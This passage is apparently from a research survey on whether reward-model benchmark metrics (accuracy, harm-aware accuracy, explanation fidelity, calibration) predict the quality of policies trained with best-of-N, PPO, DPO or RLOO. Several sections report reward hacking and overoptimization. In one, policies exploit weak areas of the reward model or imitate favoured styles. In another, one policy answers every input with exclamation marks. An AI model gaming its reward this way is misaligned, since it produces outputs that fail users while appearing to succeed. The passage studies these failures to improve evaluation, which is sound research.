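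Choosing test prompts that predict results in a given domain is harder for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N. Reward-model accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Accuracy on safety prompts was the best predictor of PPO results in ordinary chat, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.35 for accuracy on chat prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO because every update changes the whole policy. As they had GPT-4o paraphrase more of the test prompts, predictions of PPO results got steadily worse, while predictions of best-of-N results worsened less.

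If training on one kind of prompt affects the others, a reward model's weakest area may matter more than its average. Frick and colleagues put accuracy in each category of human-labeled prompts on a common scale, then scored each reward model by a quantile of its category scores. Lower quantiles generally predicted the Arena scores better, and the highest correlation for accuracy was 0.80. They argue that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. That explanation fits PPO better than their own experiment, which trained policies with DPO and so gave them no reward for discovering new weaknesses.

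*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses overoptimization to study how benchmarks should be designed. An earlier paper by the same group, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, introduced the RewardMATH benchmark, whose scores correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly. That earlier paper recommends comparing one solution with many others, and choosing right and wrong solutions that otherwise resemble each other. If the correct solutions in a test set are all written in one style and the incorrect ones in another, a reward model can score well by recognizing the style, and a policy can then earn reward by imitating it.

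### Top-weighted metrics compared with accuracy

The most direct comparison of metrics also comes from Wen and colleagues, who prepared five responses per prompt and computed several metrics from search and statistics. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with the outcome. "Best of five" is the gold reward of the response that the proxy ranks first. Chatterjee's ξ is a correlation coefficient that can also detect relationships that don't steadily rise or fall. Calibration error measures how inaccurate the probabilities implied by the scores are.

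| Metric | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, two responses | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Pairwise accuracy, five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Best of five | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

NDCG was no better than accuracy for either procedure, and reciprocal rank was about equal to accuracy. All the ranking metrics on five responses fall within 0.03 of each other, and the reported errors for individual metrics range from about 0.01 to 0.05. Without ties, Kendall's tau is accuracy on a different scale, so the 0.015 difference between the two under PPO shows that differences this small mean little.

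Testing on more responses per prompt helped a little. With the total number of responses fixed, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. This comparison leaves out the cost of ranking. When Wen and colleagues instead fixed the number of noisy pairwise judgments, longer lists of responses still helped predict best-of-N results but did not significantly improve predictions for PPO. A developer paying for human comparisons therefore has little reason to collect long lists just to predict the results of reinforcement learning.

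The poor result for calibration error is surprising, since reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as the scores' order. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests that benchmarks may predict trained policies poorly because they ignore calibration. The result in the table doesn't support this or rule it out. Doubling all of a reward model's scores can make its calibration error much worse without changing the relative sizes of the gaps, and training may depend on those relative sizes.

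Frick and colleagues found that accuracy predicted their human-judged results much better than Spearman and Kendall correlations, which had almost no relationship with those results. This need not contradict Wen and colleagues, because the correlations here measure whether a reward model ranks 20 chatbots in the same order as people do, after averaging over many prompts. Errors on individual responses, which accuracy counts, can cancel out in these averages, so a reward model may rank the chatbots correctly and still give a policy poor guidance on single prompts.

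Frick and colleagues also tested how well each reward model chose among 32 responses with checkable answers. Accuracy predicted the Arena scores better than either the correctness of the response chosen from all 32 or the highest correctness reached when choosing from fewer. They note that these two correctness measures may be more useful for training methods that are more prone to overoptimization than DPO.

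### Changing what counts as an error

If some errors don't affect training, a metric that ignores them might predict better. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* derives such a metric from its analysis of which errors matter. Take a prompt x with a preferred response $y^+$ and one or more worse responses $y_k^-$. Ordinary accuracy requires the preferred response to outscore all the others. Harm-aware accuracy also accepts an example if every worse response scores below $\bar V(x)$, the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses to that prompt:

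$$\max_k\, r(x, y_k^-) \;<\; \max\big\{\, r(x, y^+),\; \bar V(x) \,\big\}.$$

Suppose a reward model gives the policy's responses 2 points on average, and in one comparison it gives the preferred response 1 point and the worse one 1.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because a response that scores below average generally won't become more likely in training. If the worse response scored 2.5, both metrics would count an error. The same reward model can have different harm-aware accuracy for different policies, because the average depends on the policy.

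Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy with 13 reward models and four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each combination three times with RLOO, for 156 runs in total, and used ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy typically correlated better with the rise in gold reward than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also typically gave an improvement closer to the best available than choosing by ordinary accuracy. They saw similar trends with another set of prompts, a different gold reward, and a GPT model as the judge.

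No version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4 with policy quality in the main tests, and some correlations were negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help. Shang and colleagues conclude that predicting policy quality may require more than adjustments to accuracy.

Harm-aware accuracy can also be too lenient. If a test set consists mostly of responses that the reward model scores below the policy's average, almost any ordering gets a high score. The metric also doesn't count it as an error when a reward model gives an excellent response a below-average score, even though this is the main case where an error on a low-scoring response does harm.

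Another metric requires a generative reward model's explanation to be right, as well as its choice between two responses. The explanation may be wrong even when the choice is right. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone upset about a presentation that went badly. A reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic of two replies, but only because that reply contains a bulleted list, so a policy trained on such judgments may learn to write lists.

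Two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, at 74.7% and 74.1%. Both gave steadily rising rewards when used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. This result led Lai and colleagues to evaluate reward models' explanations as well as their choices. They had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair in three benchmarks, then checked whether the reward model's explanation identified the same decisive differences. Their fidelity score is the share of pairs with both the right choice and a matching explanation. RRM-32B scored 30.6% and Qwen3-14B scored 44.5%.

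Across seven reward models, the trained policy's average test score correlated with fidelity at 0.92 or more on every benchmark, and with accuracy at 0.38 or less. The last two columns below exclude RRM-32B and were calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
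| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Most of fidelity's advantage comes from RRM-32B. Without that reward model, accuracy predicts the results fairly well, and on HelpSteer3 the two metrics predict them nearly equally well. Detecting a reward model that ruins a policy is valuable, but it happened only once. The other six reward models are also closely related, since each is Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B or a version of one of these that Lai and colleagues trained. The two that produced the best policies had been trained to give explanations that match the references.

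Higher fidelity didn't always mean a better policy. Training Qwen3-14B only to choose the right response raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 by 1.4 points and lowered its fidelity by 4.4. The policy trained with the resulting reward model scored 59.4, compared with 59.1 for the policy trained with the original Qwen3-14B. The reward model with lower fidelity therefore produced the slightly better policy, though the difference is too small to count strongly against the metric. Fidelity also can't be measured for ordinary scalar reward models, because they don't explain their scores.

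### When best-of-N results and training results diverge

Best-of-N takes much less compute to test than PPO, so developers might use it to choose a reward model for training. This would have worked very well in one recent experiment. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Each pair in the benchmark contains two generally good responses, but only one meets the user's personal criteria. The researchers used six reward models for both best-of-16 and PPO, with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and no KL penalty. A larger Qwen model graded the results against each user's criteria.

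| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Best-of-16 and PPO ranked the six reward models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Benchmark accuracy correlated only 0.37 with the PPO results, mainly because InternLM2-1.8B came last on the benchmark and second under PPO. But the spread of results differed greatly between best-of-16 and PPO. All six reward models improved on the starting policy's average of 0.136 under best-of-16, while two made the policy worse under PPO. The policy trained with InternLM2-20B scored below 0.01 in two of the three subject areas, which suggests that training collapsed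 there.

Ma and colleagues present their benchmark as a strong predictor, partly because its ranking of the reward models has an NDCG of 0.93 against the PPO ranking. Here NDCG measures how well one ranking of *reward models* matches another, so the result isn't evidence about top-weighted metrics for responses. The score is also less impressive than it sounds, because a random order of six models averages 0.70 and any order with the right model first gets at least 0.90. With the right model first and the other five in random order, the average is 0.94. The benchmark therefore identified the best reward model but did no better than chance on the rest.

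The researchers also report a rank-biased overlap of 0.57. This metric measures how much two rankings share in their top one, top two, top three and so on, giving less weight to each deeper comparison. With their settings and only six models, identical rankings would score 0.74, so 0.57 is closer to perfect agreement than it looks. Two older personalized benchmarks scored 0.37.

Reward models can also perform similarly under best-of-N but differently under PPO. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained three reward models on response pairs, each judged by several annotators. One Bradley-Terry model learned from the share of annotators who preferred each response, and another only from the majority choice. The third model predicted both an average reward and its uncertainty. The three performed similarly under best-of-N, with a 13-billion-parameter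 reward model as the gold reward. The table gives their accuracy on two benchmarks, the second using human-labeled pairs from Frick and colleagues.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Human-labeled pairs | Gold reward under PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | No quick decline |
| Bradley-Terry, majority vote | 75.9% | 57.1% | Declined quickly |
| Average and uncertainty | 73.2% | 57.7% | Declined quickly |

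Of the three reward models, the one that held up under PPO had the lowest accuracy on RewardBench and the highest on human-labeled pairs. With three models this could easily be luck, but it fits Frick and colleagues' finding that accuracy on human-labeled pairs was the better predictor of policy quality.

One likely reason for the difference is the size of the score gaps. If three in four annotators prefer a response, the Bradley-Terry loss on vote shares is lowest at a gap of 1.1 points, while the loss on the majority choice keeps falling as the gap grows. Fang and colleagues confirmed that training on vote shares produced smaller gaps. Large gaps on disputed pairs don't affect best-of-N but can lead PPO toward responses that many people dislike. Gap size doesn't explain why the third model also declined.

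The paper's own method adds coarse labels (bad, ordinary or good) from an external reward model or a language-model judge. In the third model, doubling every average reward and every standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and the labels fix this problem. Reward models trained with the labels did better under best-of-N and stayed stable under PPO. However, the labels also gave them information that the other three models lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modeling uncertainty.

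Training can fail abruptly. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which covers reward models for images and video, two of four GRPO configurations that scored responses one at a time led to reward hacking. One policy came to answer every input with repeated exclamation marks, and another's hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. A reward model that scored several responses together avoided these failures. A measurement made before training has little chance of predicting a collapse like the first, because a test set is unlikely to contain a response made of exclamation marks.

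Developers can also watch for such problems during training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual comparison of average proxy and gold rewards misses disagreements among high-reward responses. It puts the two sets of scores on a common scale and compares their whole distributions every 300 training steps. The method requires a gold reward model, and the distributions can be similar even when the two models give high scores to different responses. Best-of-N results are a useful first screen for reward models, but they can't replace grading the policy's responses during training.

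### Why the answers differ

The experiments use different kinds of gold reward. Accuracy looks like a good predictor when the gold and proxy models share a base model and training data, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Shang and colleagues used 13 public reward models with different origins and found much weaker correlations. Judgments from human voters and language models also reflect their own preferences, for example about style.

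How well a metric predicts policy quality also depends on how hard the policy is optimized. PPO without a KL penalty gives a policy far more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors than DPO on a fixed set of responses. Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each PPO run across a variety of settings. This is a sensible way to measure what a reward model can achieve, but it hides any later decline, so reward models that differ mainly in how soon the policy declines will look alike. Fang and colleagues tracked the gold reward throughout training and found their largest differences in that decline.

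The best reward model can depend on the policy, either because a reward model and the policy come from different model families or because the rewards vary too little for that policy to learn quickly. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is the same for every policy, so it can't predict these differences.

Correlations also fall when the reward models being compared have similar accuracy. If accuracy and policy quality correlate at 0.7 across all reward models, the correlation falls to about 0.44 in a group whose accuracy varies half as much. The seven reward models in *R-Align* ranged only from 72.9% to 76.3% on HelpSteer3, so their accuracy was unlikely to predict policy quality.

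Finally, the number of reward models limits what any of these experiments can show. A common approximation for the 95% interval around a correlation r from n reward models is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

| Experiment | Reward models | Measurement | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, PPO | 10 | Accuracy | 0.61 | −0.03 to 0.90 |
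| Frick and colleagues, DPO | 9 | Best measurement | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Shang and colleagues, RLOO | 13 | Upper limit for all versions of accuracy | 0.40 | −0.19 to 0.78 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Fidelity, HelpSteer3 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Ma and colleagues, PPO | 6 | Accuracy | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

These intervals are rough, especially for rank correlations and for Wen and colleagues, whose 90 pairs reuse the same ten models. Still, they show that a correlation of 0.4 among 13 reward models is compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a strong positive one, so the low figures in the table don't contradict the higher ones. Collecting more test pairs doesn't narrow the intervals. Ma and colleagues describe their rankings as statistically robust because they measured each reward model's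 accuracy on around a thousand pairs per subject area. That makes the six accuracies precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six reward models and is just as uncertain.

When so few reward models are compared, a single one can change the correlation a lot. In the data from Frick and colleagues, average accuracy on questions with checkable answers correlates at 0.60 with the Arena scores, but this falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, the reward model that produced the best policy.

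Comparing many metrics also raises the risk that the best one correlates with policy quality by chance. On human-labeled pairs alone, Frick and colleagues compared seven metrics in seven categories of prompts, or 49 combinations. Even if 49 independent measurements were unrelated to the results of nine policies, the highest correlation among them would typically be about 0.7. The real measurements overlap heavily, which reduces the risk, but the best of them would probably do worse on a new set of reward models.

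An experiment would need about 47 reward models, with at least one training run for each, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.4 from zero. None of these experiments used more than 17 reward models to train policies.
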